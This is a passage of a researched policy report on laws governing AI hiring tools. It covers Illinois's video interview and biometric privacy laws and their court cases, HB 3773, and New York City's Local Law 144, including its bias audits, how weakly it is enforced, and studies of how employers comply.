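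HireVue also faced pressures that had little to do with Illinois legislators. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2021) pointed out that it had filed a complaint with the Federal Trade Commission a year before the announcement, calling HireVue's tools unproven, invasive and prone to bias. EPIC had an interest in claiming credit, but it also reported that HireVue acknowledged the public outcry. Kahn (2021), in *HireVue drops facial monitoring amid A.I. algorithm audit*, connected the news with a review of the company's algorithm. With so many possible causes, HireVue's withdrawal of facial analysis is weak evidence for the act's influence. The withdrawal also did not end the practice that the act regulates, as Wired's *Job Screening Service Halts Facial Analysis of Applicants* (2021) noted that the company still used intonation and behaviour to assess people.

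Another Illinois law, the Biometric Information Privacy Act, could have made companies wary of scanning applicants' faces because, unlike the video interview act, it let applicants sue.

### The biometric law and its lawsuits

The Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 covers fingerprints, voiceprints, scans of the retina or iris, and scans of hand or face geometry. Its duties resemble those of the video interview act. A private company must tell people in writing what it is collecting, why and for how long, and get a written release. It must also publish a schedule for destroying the data. The main difference is a private right of action, which lets any person "aggrieved" by a violation sue for $1,000 if the company was negligent and $5,000 if it was reckless or acted intentionally, or for actual damages if they are higher. The winner can also recover legal fees, which makes it worthwhile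 for lawyers to bring cases on behalf of large groups.

In *Rosenbach v. Six Flags Entertainment Corporation* (2019), the Illinois Supreme Court decided how much harm a person must show to sue. Stacy Rosenbach had bought her 14-year-old son a season pass to an amusement park, which took his thumbprint without giving either of them the written information or obtaining a release. Nobody had stolen or misused the print, and an appeals court had held that a "technical violation" alone did not make him an aggrieved person.

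All seven justices disagreed. They observed that Illinois legislators had required proof of actual damage in the state's consumer fraud law but not in this one. Illinois courts had also understood "aggrieved" for more than a century to include a person whose legal rights were violated. The justices also rejected the word "technical". The act lets people refuse before a company takes a biometric identifier that they can never change, so a company that skips the notice removes the protection the legislature created, an injury the justices called "real and significant."

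The ruling made large settlements possible. Facebook alone agreed to pay $650 million to Illinois users over the face recognition it used to suggest tags in photos. The sums at stake grew again in February 2023, when the state supreme court decided *Cothron v. White Castle*, about a restaurant chain that scanned its employees' fingerprints. The company argued that a claim arises only the first time it takes or discloses a person's data, according to the Illinois Legislative Reference Bureau's *2023 Case Report* (2023). The court held that a new claim arises with every scan and every transmission. The justices split four to three, according to the Illinois State Bar Association's *Cothron v. White Castle System, Inc* (2023).

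This alarmed employers because damages could add up with every scan. A worker who scans a finger twice a shift for 250 shifts a year makes 2,500 scans in five years, the time limit for suing. At $1,000 each, the amount for negligent violations, that is $2.5 million for one worker. The Federalist Society's *Biometric Privacy Ruling at Illinois Supreme Court Could Cost White Castle Billions* gives the scale of the possible total in its title. The majority said judges may award less and asked the legislature to review the damages.

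The Institute for Legal Reform (2026), an affiliate of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, objects to the lawsuits more broadly, complaining that court rulings on the act have "facilitated no-injury lawsuits and extraordinary statutory damages". *Rosenbach* answers the objection to no-injury lawsuits well. Notice and consent exist so that a person can refuse in time, and a rule that people could sue only after a leak would come too late for that. The objection to the damages is much stronger. The dissenters in *Cothron* thought that a person loses control of biometric data only the first time a company takes it, and it is hard to see how the 2,000th scan of the same finger does as much harm as the first.

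Illinois legislators accepted the second part and left the first alone. Their August 2024 amendment treats repeated collection from the same person by the same method as one violation, with one recovery of damages. In April 2026 a federal appeals court held in *Clay v. Union Pacific* that this limit also applies to lawsuits that were already pending (Sidley, *Seventh Circuit Limits Potential Damages Under BIPA, Holds 2024 Amendment Applies Retroactively*, 2026). The judges reasoned that the amendment changed only the remedy, not the conduct the law forbids. The worker in the example above could now claim $1,000 for the collection of the fingerprint. The ruling does not bind Illinois state courts. Sidley reports that people still file claims frequently.

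One of the biometric cases also tested the video interview act. In 2022 six Illinois residents sued HireVue for collecting scans of their faces during interviews. HireVue argued that the video interview act displaced the biometric law because it was more specific. Had that argument succeeded, the company would have avoided the biometric law's large penalties, and the video interview act has none. Judge Jeremy Daniel rejected it in *Deyerler v. HireVue, Inc* (2024), finding no sign that legislators had meant to take away anybody's right to sue. An employer or vendor can comply with both laws at once. Daniel dismissed the claim that HireVue had profited from the biometric data itself but allowed the other claims to proceed.

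HireVue argued that nine of the ten interviews at issue in the case had collected no visual data, according to Bloomberg Law's *HireVue Attempts to Escape Biometrics Suit Over AI Interviews* (2022), and its executive declared that only one of the six plaintiffs had gone through an AI assessment. If that was right, five of them had sued over an analysis that never took place. A clear notice from the employer would have told them which kind of interview they were getting.

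The case ended without a ruling on the facts. The judge refused to dismiss a revised complaint in late 2025, but the three remaining applicants dropped the case two months later, according to Bloomberg Law's *Job Seekers Drop HireVue Lawsuit Over Biometric Data Collection* (2026). A joint dismissal can follow a private settlement, or it can mean the plaintiffs gave up.

The comparison between the two Illinois laws is somewhat unfair to the video interview act. Employers scan fingerprints at time clocks every day, and only some of them score video interviews, so the biometric law would produce more cases however the two laws were enforced. Private suits have also been an expensive way to enforce it. Still, under the biometric law a judge decides in public whether a company is covered. The Legislative Reference Bureau describes a case in which an Illinois appeals court ruled that the law didn't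 cover Apple, because its phones keep face and fingerprint data on the user's own device, outside the company's control. Under the video interview act, an employer can decide on its own that it isn't covered, without telling anyone.

### HB 3773 and its missing rules

In 2024 legislators amended the Illinois Human Rights Act, the state's main civil rights law, instead of repairing the video interview act, which remains in force. The amendment, HB 3773, took effect on January 1, 2026. It covers AI in employment decisions from recruitment to dismissal, and makes it a civil rights violation to use AI that has the effect of discriminating against a protected group or to fail to give notice that AI is in use. Because the discrimination test is based on effect, a worker need not prove that the employer intended to discriminate. The law also bars employers from using zip codes as a stand-in for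 a protected characteristic.

| | Video interview act (in force 2020) | Biometric law (2008) | HB 3773 (in force 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | AI analysis of recorded interviews | Fingerprints, voiceprints, and eye, hand and face scans | AI in employment decisions generally |
| Definition of the technology | None | List of identifiers | Broad definition of AI |
| Consent | Required, in no set form | Written release | Not required |
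| Route for complaints | None named | Lawsuit by the person affected | Charge filed with the Department of Human Rights |

The definition of AI closes one of the gaps in the older act. *Illinois Proposes Rules on AI in Employment State Law* (Gage, Evans and colleagues, 2026) quotes it as covering any machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs, including "predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions". A vendor of interview scores would have difficulty arguing that its product falls outside this definition. A simple spreadsheet formula probably does fall outside it, because it applies a rule that somebody wrote and infers nothing.

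Legislators left the timing, content and delivery of the notice to the Department of Human Rights, which published proposed rules on May 15, 2026. According to Seyfarth's *Illinois Department of Human Rights Temporarily Withdraws Proposed Rules* (2026), employers would have had to notify people whenever AI "influences or facilitates" a decision. This is a much broader test than the video interview act's "solely", and the duty would have applied even if a recruiter had also looked at the ranking. The notice would have named the product and its vendor, the decision it influences, the data it collects and a person to contact, among other details. The rules' examples included software that analyses facial expressions or voice in interviews.

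NFIB, which represents small businesses, had complained that an earlier draft took too little account of their constraints and imposed unreasonable burdens. The objection is somewhat persuasive for a shop whose owner has never noticed that its hiring website includes an AI feature, but less so for a company that pays for a product to rank applicants, since the vendor can supply most of the notice.

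On June 2, just over two weeks after publishing the rules, the department withdrew them and cancelled the public hearing. It cited a need to work with other state agencies and gave no new date. In late August, *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026) still described the rulemaking as postponed.

The delay leaves unsettled whether employers must notify applicants as well as employees. Cunningham and Witt describe the statute as requiring notice to employees, while Seyfarth describes a duty to applicants as well. The withdrawn rules would have explicitly included "prospective employees". Until the department issues new rules, less cautious employers may not notify applicants. Rejected applicants are the people least likely to find out about the software on their own. They can now file a charge if it discriminates against them, but without notice they may have no reason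 to.

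## Who is covered and who checks: New York City's hiring law

In 2021, New York City went further than Illinois by requiring employers that use certain hiring software to have an outsider test it for bias every year and to publish the results. The city began enforcing the law in July 2023. That autumn, researchers searched the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audits. That figure is hard to judge because nobody outside the companies knows how many of them the law covers.

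### What an employer must do

New York City Council's *Local Law 144* (2021) regulates "automated employment decision tools". It covers tools that draw on machine learning, statistical modeling, data analytics or AI, issue a score, classification or recommendation, and serve "to substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making". An employer or employment agency must have an independent auditor test such a tool before using it to screen people for a job or promotion in the city, and every year after that. The auditor compares how often the tool favours people of each sex and race, and the employer posts a summary on its website.

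Employers must also notify candidates who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool, and tell them which qualifications and characteristics it will assess. The notice must let candidates request "an alternative selection process or accommodation", but the rules do not require employers to provide an alternative, according to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023). DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) therefore overstates this provision by calling it a right to opt out. An Illinois applicant can at least stop the software from evaluating their video by refusing consent.

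The penalty is at most $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one. Every day of unaudited use is a separate violation, so thirty days could cost up to $44,000. Missing notices could cost far more, since the law treats a failure to notify "a candidate" as a separate violation. If that means one violation per person, an employer that failed to notify 1,000 applicants could owe hundreds of thousands of dollars. *Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024), a study based on 17 interviews with auditors and other experts on the law, reports that one auditor said it was unclear whether the fines apply per candidate. Candidates keep their existing rights to sue, but the law creates no new right to sue over a missing audit or notice.

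### How the coverage narrowed

Laurie Cumbo, the council's majority leader, introduced the first bill in February 2020. Bloomberg Law's *NYC Council Bill Would Regulate Use of Algorithms in Hiring* (2020) described it as an early local response to "hiring robots". The main duty fell on technology companies, which, according to National Law Review, would have had to audit their tools every year before selling them in the city. The bill covered tools that filter candidates for hire or for "any term, condition or privilege of employment", a phrase that could have applied to much more than hiring.

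Civil rights groups thought even this version too weak. In a letter published by BetaNYC (2020), a coalition asked the council to make employers and vendors fix unequal results as well as measure them. NYCLU (2020) testified that the bill would "give cover to vendors", and Cahn (2020), the lawyer who had criticised the city's task force, wanted a much wider definition. In February 2021, 20 groups asked the council, in a letter posted by the Center for Democracy & Technology (2021), to protect disabled people, of whom about 34% had jobs, compared with 79% of people without disabilities. By April some groups had given up on audits. S.T.O.P., the organisation Cahn runs, called the bill a "rubber stamp" for Silicon Valley in its *Letter to Council Member Cumbo on Amending Intro 1894-2020* and demanded a moratorium on the tools.

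The groups got little of what they had asked for. The law the council passed in November 2021 covers only hiring and promotion, and its audits need not consider disability or age. An employer that finds a large gap between groups must publish it but may keep using the tool. The council also moved the audit duty from the seller to the employer. Groves and colleagues attribute this mainly to the limits of the city's jurisdiction, since most developers are based elsewhere. That explanation is not entirely convincing, because the first bill would have regulated sales in the city, wherever the seller was based. Moving the duty also made audits harder, because the seller usually holds the data an auditor needs.

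The council left "substantially assist" undefined, so its meaning depended on the rules that the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had to write. The department published a draft in September 2022 and a second in December. It later said it had changed the definition of a covered tool in the second draft "to ensure greater focus". That draft, *Proposed Rule Amendments* (NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, 2022), already contained the strict reading kept in the final rule.

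That draft drew 175 pages of written comments, according to JD Supra. Groves and colleagues analysed 46 comments from January 2023. Vendors and hiring platforms generally found the rules too broad and burdensome, and one platform wanted an internal team to do the independent auditor's job. Civil society groups frequently asked the department to drop the "substantially assist" test, because employers could use it to declare themselves exempt. Industry commenters wanted to keep it. Labour unions hardly took part. Some of the researchers had submitted comments on the civil society side, so their account is not neutral. But auditors who knew how the law was drafted also told the researchers that vendors and large employers had lobbied to weaken the definition.

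The phrase is in the statute, so the department could not have dropped it. But the department could have interpreted it more broadly, for instance to cover any score that a recruiter sees before deciding.

Some objections were practical. On the city's rulemaking page, NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)*, the hospital system NYU Langone Health reported receiving 368,536 applications for 12,796 posts in one fiscal year. It wrote that it could not process them effectively without data analytics, and that a notice period of ten business days would delay hiring nurses. The final rule largely resolves the concern about delay, because an employer can put the notice on its careers page or in the job posting, and the ten days can pass before many people apply.

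One late change, however, extended the rule to more kinds of software. The December draft covered only techniques refined through cross-validation or through separate training and testing data, which are standard ways to check a statistical model. The final rule removed that condition, as Mondaq's *NYC issues final regulations on automated employment decision tools law* explains.

| Version | Who arranges the audit | Decisions covered | When a tool counts |
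|---|---|---|---|
| First bill (February 2020) | The seller | Hiring and any term, condition or privilege of employment | It filters candidates so as to establish a preferred one |
| Law as passed (November 2021) | The employer | Hiring and promotion | It substantially assists or replaces human discretion |
| Second draft rule (December 2022) | The employer | Hiring and promotion | Strict reading of "substantially assist", and a narrow list of techniques |
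| Final rule (April 2023) | The employer | Hiring and promotion | Same strict reading, and a wider list of techniques |

### One tool, two employers

Under the final rule, an employer's use of a tool counts in three situations:

- The employer relies on the tool's output alone.
- The employer gives the output more weight than any other criterion.
- The employer uses the output to overrule a conclusion drawn from other factors, including a human decision.

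Suppose two employers buy the same program, which scores each résumé from 0 to 100. Both combine that score with a recruiter's rating and a skills test, each also out of 100, and interview everyone whose combined score is at least 60. The first employer gives the software's score 40% of the weight and the other two 30% each. The second weighs all three equally. An applicant gets 80 from the recruiter, 70 on the skills test and 20 from the software. Her combined score is 53 at the first employer and 57 at the second, so neither interviews her. If the software had given her 50, her combined scores would have been 65 and 67, and both employers would have interviewed her.

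A job applicant loses interviews at two employers because of the same hiring software, but only the first employer has to commission an audit and warn her. The law does not apply to the second because the software's score does not outweigh its other criteria.

The first employer could avoid the law without changing any hiring decision. It could ask the recruiter to average the rating and the skills test into one "overall assessment" worth 60% of the combined mark. Every applicant's combined mark would stay the same, but the software's 40% would no longer be the largest share. The department might recognize this workaround, but it would first have to learn how the employer calculates its marks.

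Few recruiters work with percentages. Perhaps more often, someone looks at a ranking, reads some of the résumés and forms an opinion, but could not say how much the ranking counted. Groves and colleagues point out that "assisting" depends on how people in an organisation work, and that inspecting the software will not reveal it.

The rule is firmer about software that works without a human. In one of its examples, an employer uses a tool only to screen résumés at an early stage, and it needs an audit even though people make the final decision. The law should therefore also apply where recruiters read only the résumés above a cutoff, a case that the word "solely" leaves open in Illinois.

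A tool is also covered only if a computer chooses, at least in part, the inputs and how much each one matters. A formula whose weights a manager sets by hand falls outside the law, even if the manager chose them to discriminate, though other laws forbid that. Groves and colleagues conclude that the law reaches only deep learning, the technique behind large neural networks. This seems too strong, since the computer also sets the weights in an ordinary statistical regression. The council listed spreadsheets as an example of an exempt tool, so employers avoided the argument over them that had occupied the city's task force.

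### Auditors without a supervisor

Under the final rule, an independent auditor cannot have helped to build, distribute or use the tool, and during the audit cannot work for the employer or the vendor or hold a financial interest in either. But the law requires no qualifications, and no body licenses auditors or reviews their work. A member of the public who signed as Chris had warned the department about this. He wrote that auditing was becoming an industry with its own interests, and that in finance, auditors are regulated as well as the companies they audit.

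Auditors interviewed for *Auditing Work* disagreed about whether they could advise a client on fixing a tool and still be independent. Some employers had early audits done in-house, reasoning that another department was independent enough, though the ban on employment relationships should rule that out.

Getting the data was harder than doing the calculations. The law binds employers, so auditors had to persuade vendors to cooperate, which one auditor called among "the biggest obstacles" to compliance. Nondisclosure agreements between employers and vendors also got in the way. The city gave little guidance on which records to include, and the same auditor said a dishonest auditor could "very easily pick rows that would give stellar results". The rules prohibit guessing a candidate's race or sex, but some auditors reported that people still inferred them from names. One client with no data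 on sex assumed that half of its applicants were women.

The auditors also described benefits. One reported that the audit gave clients a single document about their AI system and that clients began to think about responsible use. Another felt such a document showed ordinary staff that they could have a say in how the company uses AI. The interviews cannot show how common the abuses or the benefits were, because the researchers sent 42 invitations and many auditors did not take part.

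### Searching for the audits

Wright and colleagues' *Null Compliance* (2024) tested the law from a job seeker's perspective. The researchers recruited 155 students from a lecture class at Cornell University and trained them for an hour. Between October 24 and November 9, 2023, the students searched employers' websites and their LinkedIn and Indeed pages, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. They recorded anything that might be a bias audit or a notice, and the researchers then checked these records and discarded the mistaken ones.

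The list of employers came mostly from the university's careers office, which knew where recent graduates had found work. The researchers added the country's top 100 internship providers and the employers they had found in a pilot search, removed those with no plausible connection to New York, and drew 391 at random.

| | Employers | Audit reports | Notices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
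| Not advertising jobs there at the time | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 391 | 18 | 13 |

Only 11 employers had posted both documents. About 5% had posted an audit, which may overstate the share among employers in general because the pilot search looked for companies with audits. The students could also have missed some, and Consumer Reports found two more audits by emailing the employers. But a document that a trained searcher cannot find in half an hour is not much use to an applicant. In unsuccessful searches, the students clicked through an average of 17 to 19 pages. Disclosures were in page footers, drop-down menus and lists of other legal statements.

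Some of the documents were confusing. One employer posted an audit under a long disclaimer that its tool was not really covered. In several statements that students took for notices, companies denied using such tools or relying on them alone. An employer that does not rely on a tool alone can still be covered, because the law also applies when the tool's score outweighs every other factor.

### Why an employer might post nothing

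Wright and colleagues introduced the term "null compliance" for what they found at the other employers. It means that the public cannot tell whether an employer is obeying the law, not that the employer is partly complying. Researchers can therefore count the employers that comply but not those that break the law. The term also fits Illinois's empty file.

The study gives seven possible reasons for a missing document. The employer may use no hiring tool, or may have decided that its tool falls outside the definition. It may use a covered tool without having heard of the law, or may still be looking for an auditor. It may have completed an audit and decided not to publish it. It may have sent its notices by email or post, which the rule allows, though this would explain only a missing notice. Or it may have posted the documents where few people would find them, although the rule requires them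 to be clear and conspicuous. Some of these reasons are lawful and others are clear violations, so a job seeker who finds no document can't tell whether the employer broke the law.

An employer may withhold a finished audit on a lawyer's advice. Local Law 144 sets no passing mark, but federal officials have long treated it as a warning sign when one group's selection rate is below four-fifths of the top group's. As with Illinois's reporting duty, a bad figure would be useful evidence in a lawsuit, and no federal rule protects an employer for having disclosed it. Wright and colleagues calculate that fines for a year of unaudited use could reach at most $547,500, and argue that a lawsuit could cost much more. But iTutorGroup settled its age discrimination case for $365,000, less than that maximum. The likelihood of each cost matters more. When the study came out, its researchers knew of no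 complaint to the city, so a lawyer could reasonably treat the fine as a remote risk.

The evidence that employers withhold unfavorable audits is indirect but fairly strong. Several auditors told the researchers that clients had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post it. Nearly all the published audits reported figures at or above the four-fifths line, as we would expect if employers withheld the bad ones. Employers with good tools would also publish such figures, but auditors said many tools on the market fall short of that line.

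Of the 26 employers that answered the emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One said it had stopped using such tools for New York jobs to comply with the law but still used them elsewhere. This is a larger effect than any observed from Illinois's video law, but nobody knows if it helped applicants. A commenter named Tim had told the department that a recruiter typically glances at a résumé for ten seconds and records no reason for rejecting it. The law does not require audits of such recruiters. Wright and colleagues recommend that employers also report on the human alternative, so that candidates can compare it with the automated tool.

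They also recommend covering any system that turns applicants' data into a score or ranking, however the employer claims to use it. Both employers in the example above would then need an audit. A common public repository would let anyone see who had filed one.

### The comptroller checks the checkers

In December 2025 the office of Thomas DiNapoli, the state comptroller, published an audit of how the department had enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025. The office judged the enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper.

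The department relied mainly on complaints, so the comptroller's staff tested the complaint process by calling 311, the city's information line. They found that 75% of their test calls about hiring tools never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to complain to the employer accused of breaking the law. The department had received very few real complaints (two in two years, according to the blog post *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*) and had not looked into why.

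The department had also reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, involving the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and the public posting. The department had written an "Enforcement Workbook" for such reviews but did not use it, and did not consult the city's technology office, which had agreed to help.

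Even the comptroller's count doesn't cover most employers. The 32 companies came from employers that Cornell researchers and the American Civil Liberties Union had listed as having published audits. Neither the department's review nor the comptroller's second look at it covered the employers that had posted nothing, where the more serious violations would be.

The comptroller made 13 recommendations. The department accepted ten in full and one in part, promising among other things to route complaints properly, train its staff, consult the technology office and ask employers to demonstrate their tools. Timko and Schmidt list three things it declined to do:

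- study why so few people complain
- set up a process for finding violations without complaints
- fully investigate the potential violations in the audit, though it might look at some of them

The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that limited resources kept it to a mainly complaint-driven approach. The point about resources is reasonable, since checking how an employer weighs a score means interviewing recruiters and reading internal documents. The point about evidence is weak, because applicants can hardly complain about a tool they have never heard of, and most test complaints were misrouted. Under those conditions, an agency that waits for complaints will see little evidence whether or not employers obey the law.

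### Can the city act without a complaint?

Wright and colleagues write that enforcement depends on complaints and that the law gives the department no power to investigate proactively. Timko and Schmidt report that the law allows proactive enforcement but that the department rarely uses it.

The text of Local Law 144 largely reconciles them. Its penalty section makes any violator liable, and its enforcement section lets the city's lawyers go to court to correct "any violation". Neither section requires a complaint, so the city can act on a news report, a federal case or its own reading of a company's website. The review of 32 companies was a step of that kind. But Wright and colleagues are right about investigation, because nothing in the law expressly empowers the department to demand an employer's records or question its recruiters. The department's general powers under the city charter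 may fill some of that gap.

The missing power matters most for employers that post nothing. The department can check a published audit from its own offices, but to find out whether an employer should have published one, it needs to know how that employer makes its decisions. As in Illinois, a short filing from every employer that uses hiring software would have helped, because employers would then have had to sign any claim that they were exempt.

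### Signs of change in 2026

The law and its rule did not change in 2026. In August, the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's page *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)* still referred readers to the 2021 law and said that enforcement "will begin" in July 2023.

The department has changed more. Sam Levine, formerly of the Federal Trade Commission, became commissioner early in the year. In November the law firm WilmerHale told clients to expect more aggressive enforcement from an agency with more money and staff, in an alert titled *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026). That weakens the department's earlier argument about resources, but the alert concerns the department's work in general and does not show that hiring tools are a priority. The Chief, a newspaper that covers the city's public employees, reported in October that the city was preparing a more concrete strategy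 on AI and workers (*As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*).

Connecticut's legislators borrowed from New York's framework but left out its central duty, which is to commission a bias audit. Their law, SB5, takes effect in October 2027 and covers tools whose output is "a substantial factor" in an employment decision, according to Cunningham and Witt. Employers will have to give applicants and employees written notice that includes the tool's name, its purpose and the data it uses. Courts and the state's human rights commission may consider evidence of anti-bias testing when they judge a discrimination claim, so an employer can use a good test result in its defence without being required to publish bad ones.

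## What the mandated bias audits measured

The bias audits that New York City employers published consist mostly of tables showing the rate at which a hiring tool favoured applicants of each sex and race, and how each group's rate compares with the highest. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) collected 116 of these audits and examined their contents. The rates are easy to calculate, but the results can change considerably depending on which applicants are counted, and the city left much of that choice to employers, vendors and auditors.

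### The required calculation

For a tool that decides who moves forward, the auditor starts with the *selection rate* of each group and then divides it by the highest rate to get the *impact ratio*:

- selection rate = people in the group who advance ÷ people in the group who applied
- impact ratio = the group's selection rate ÷ the selection rate of the most selected group

Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and the tool advances 50 of the men and 40 of the women. The selection rates are 50% and 40%. The men's impact ratio is 1.0 and the women's is 40% ÷ 50%, or 0.8.

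Some tools only give each applicant a score. For these the auditor finds the median, the middle score of the whole sample, and calculates each group's *scoring rate*:

- scoring rate = people in the group who score above the median ÷ people in the group with a score

The impact ratio is then the group's scoring rate divided by the highest scoring rate of any group. An earlier draft of the rule used average scores, and one auditor told Groves and colleagues that the switch to the median caused delays and extra work.

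The auditor calculates a ratio for each of two sexes, seven categories of race and ethnicity taken from a federal form, and the 14 combinations of the two, so a full audit contains 23 ratios. The combinations matter because a tool can reject men and women at the same overall rate, and black and white applicants at the same overall rate, while still rejecting black women more often than any other group. An auditor may omit the ratio for a group that makes up less than 2% of the data, but must justify the omission and still publish the group's size and rate.

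The city sets no pass mark. In the final rule, the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection illustrates the calculation with a tool that scores 168 applicants for "culture fit". Asian women have a ratio of 0.33 because 25% of them score above the median, compared with 75% of Hispanic men. The department does not comment on this figure. The example includes only 12 Asian women, so one more high score would have raised their ratio to 0.44.

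### The four-fifths rule

Most readers of an audit compare its ratios with 0.8, a threshold from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which federal agencies issued in 1978. Under the guidelines' four-fifths rule, the agencies generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact, meaning that a practice disadvantages one group, whether or not anyone intended it. The women's ratio in the example is exactly 0.8, but it would have been 0.78 if the tool had advanced 39 of them instead of 40.

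The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal employment discrimination law, has called the four-fifths rule "merely a rule of thumb". The rule is not the legal test of discrimination. An employer with a ratio below 0.8 can defend its procedure by showing that it is job-related and necessary for the business. An employer with a higher ratio can still lose a case, for instance because another part of its hiring process discriminates. The ratio also does not reflect sample size. Advancing four of ten women and five of ten men gives the same ratio as advancing 4,000 of 10,000 women and 5,000 of 10,000 men, but the first gap is one person and could easily be chance.

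Federal support for the rule is weakening. In July 2026 the EEOC was planning to rescind the interpretive parts of the guidelines, with final action projected for November, according to National Law Review. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the proposal had gone to the White House for review. Also in July, the EEOC (2026) proposed to end the EEO-1 workforce reports that employers file. Seyfarth noted that the commission's 2-1 vote only opened the proposal for public comment.

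Neither change would alter New York's formula, which the city's own rule sets. But that rule defines its race and sex categories as the ones employers must report on the EEO-1 form, so the department might have to rewrite the definition. Employers might also worry less about publishing a ratio below 0.8 if the EEOC stops treating it as a warning sign, although applicants could still sue under the civil rights statute itself.

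### Applicants of unknown sex or race

Many applicants do not state their sex or race. The auditor leaves them out of the ratios and reports how many there were. If ten more people had applied in the example above without giving their sex, they would make up less than 5% of the 210 applicants. The table shows how much they could change the women's ratio.

| The ten unknown applicants | Women's selection rate | Women's impact ratio |
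|---|---|---|
| Left out, as the rule allows | 40 of 100, or 40% | 0.80 |
| All women, none advanced | 40 of 110, or 36% | 0.73 |
| All women, all advanced | 50 of 110, or 45% | 0.91 |

Gerchick and colleagues applied this method to the published audits. For each group, they calculated the lowest and highest selection rates that the missing applicants would allow:

- lowest rate = known members who advanced ÷ (known members + unknown applicants)
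- highest rate = (known members who advanced + unknown applicants) ÷ (known members + unknown applicants)

They then divided both by the published rate of the most selected group, holding the other groups' rates fixed. Among the audits that disclosed how many applicants were missing, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8.

That figure describes an extreme case in which all the missing applicants belong to the group in question and the tool rejected every one of them, which cannot be true of several groups at once. When the researchers instead assumed that the missing applicants had the same mix of sexes and races as the known ones, the share of tools that fall short dropped to 28%. They doubt this assumption too, because earlier research suggests that people who withhold such information differ from those who give it. The true share is unknown, but even 28% is too high for a reader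 to take a published 0.85 at face value.

In 83% of the audits, some applicants' race or sex was unknown, and in several, these applicants far outnumbered the rest. If our example included 200 applicants of unknown sex, the women's selection rate could be anywhere from 13% to 80%.

### Finding and preserving the audits

Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours collecting audits. The team of six, two of them at the American Civil Liberties Union, began searching when the law took effect in July 2023 and continued periodically for about 18 months. There was no public list, so they read employers' careers pages, job descriptions and privacy policies. They also searched auditors' websites, where one audit often led them to others by the same firm.

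The collection runs to early November 2024 and contains 44 reports from 31 organisations. These include 116 audits, because one report can cover several tools or jobs. About 2% of Fortune 500 companies, or roughly ten, had published an audit. The researchers contrast this with an industry estimate that more than 98% of those companies use software to track applicants. The contrast is somewhat unfair, because tracking software may only store applications without scoring anyone. But if even a tenth of those companies used a tool the law covers, nearly 50 should have published an audit.

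Employers and auditors often overwrote the previous year's audit by posting the new one at the same web address. The researchers began to save permanent copies, but they had to drop one report that vanished before they had preserved it properly. An employer that continues to use a tool needs a new audit every year, but the researchers found 2024 successors for only 13 of the 25 reports they had found for 2023. Some of the other 12 employers and vendors may have stopped using or selling the tool, or may have posted the new audit somewhere the researchers did not look.

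The audits also lacked basic facts. The rule requires the date the employer first used the tool, but 86% of the audits omitted it. In 62%, the researchers could not tell which jobs the tool was for, though the rule does not require employers to publish this. A few did not name the auditor. Without a version number, readers could not tell whether a ratio changed between 2023 and 2024 because the applicants were different or because the vendor had altered the software.

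### Whose data the auditors used

The rule requires auditors to use historical data, meaning records of the tool's use on real applicants. They may use invented or simulated test data only when there are too few records for a statistically significant audit, and they must explain why. Gerchick and colleagues found that 75% of the reports used historical data and 16% used test data. They could not identify the type in the remaining 9%.

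Some of the test data was worthless. In at least one case, applicants' scores came from a random number generator. Random scores give every group the same chance of scoring above the median, so the ratios will be close to 1 regardless of how the real tool behaves. Another test set produced exactly equal selection rates for all groups.

A less obvious problem with historical data is that pooling it can hide a disparity at one employer. An auditor may pool records from several employers that use the same tool, and an employer may rely on the result if it contributed its own records or has never used the tool. Suppose a large employer's cutoff advances 500 of 1,000 men and 500 of 1,000 women, while a small employer sets a stricter cutoff and advances 20 of 100 men and 10 of 100 women. The small employer's own ratio is 0.5. In the pooled data, 520 of 1,100 men and 510 of 1,100 women advance,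 for a ratio of 0.98, which both employers can publish.

Readers of an audit report usually could not tell how much of its data came from the employer that posted it. The researchers found identical results, which they call "silent duplicates", in reports from different employers. JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington all used tools from HireVue, the video interview company, and their reports probably drew in part on the same calculations by the auditor DCI Consulting Group. Pooling data across employers may well make this lawful, but a job seeker comparing the four companies might think each had been tested separately.

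The median creates a similar problem for scoring tools, because employers rarely interview everyone in the top half. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, which gives a ratio of 1.0. If the employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers and 15 of them are men, the women's ratio at that cutoff is 0.33, but the auditor does not have to report it. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that auditors report gaps along the whole range of scores and explain how employers use the scores.

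### Do employers publish only good results?

*Null Compliance*, the study in which students searched employers' websites in late 2023, also analysed 386 ratios from 13 distinct audit reports. The researchers reported that 96% of the ratios were above 0.8, although they counted only nine below it, which would make the share nearly 98%. They saw the high share as consistent with employers withholding bad results.

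In Gerchick and colleagues' larger collection, 53% of audits had at least one ratio below 0.8. This can be consistent with the previous finding because a full audit contains 23 ratios. If each ratio had an independent 3% chance of falling below 0.8, about half of all audits would contain at least one that did. This is only a rough check, since low ratios probably cluster in the same audits, but it shows that even when few ratios are low, many audits can have at least one.

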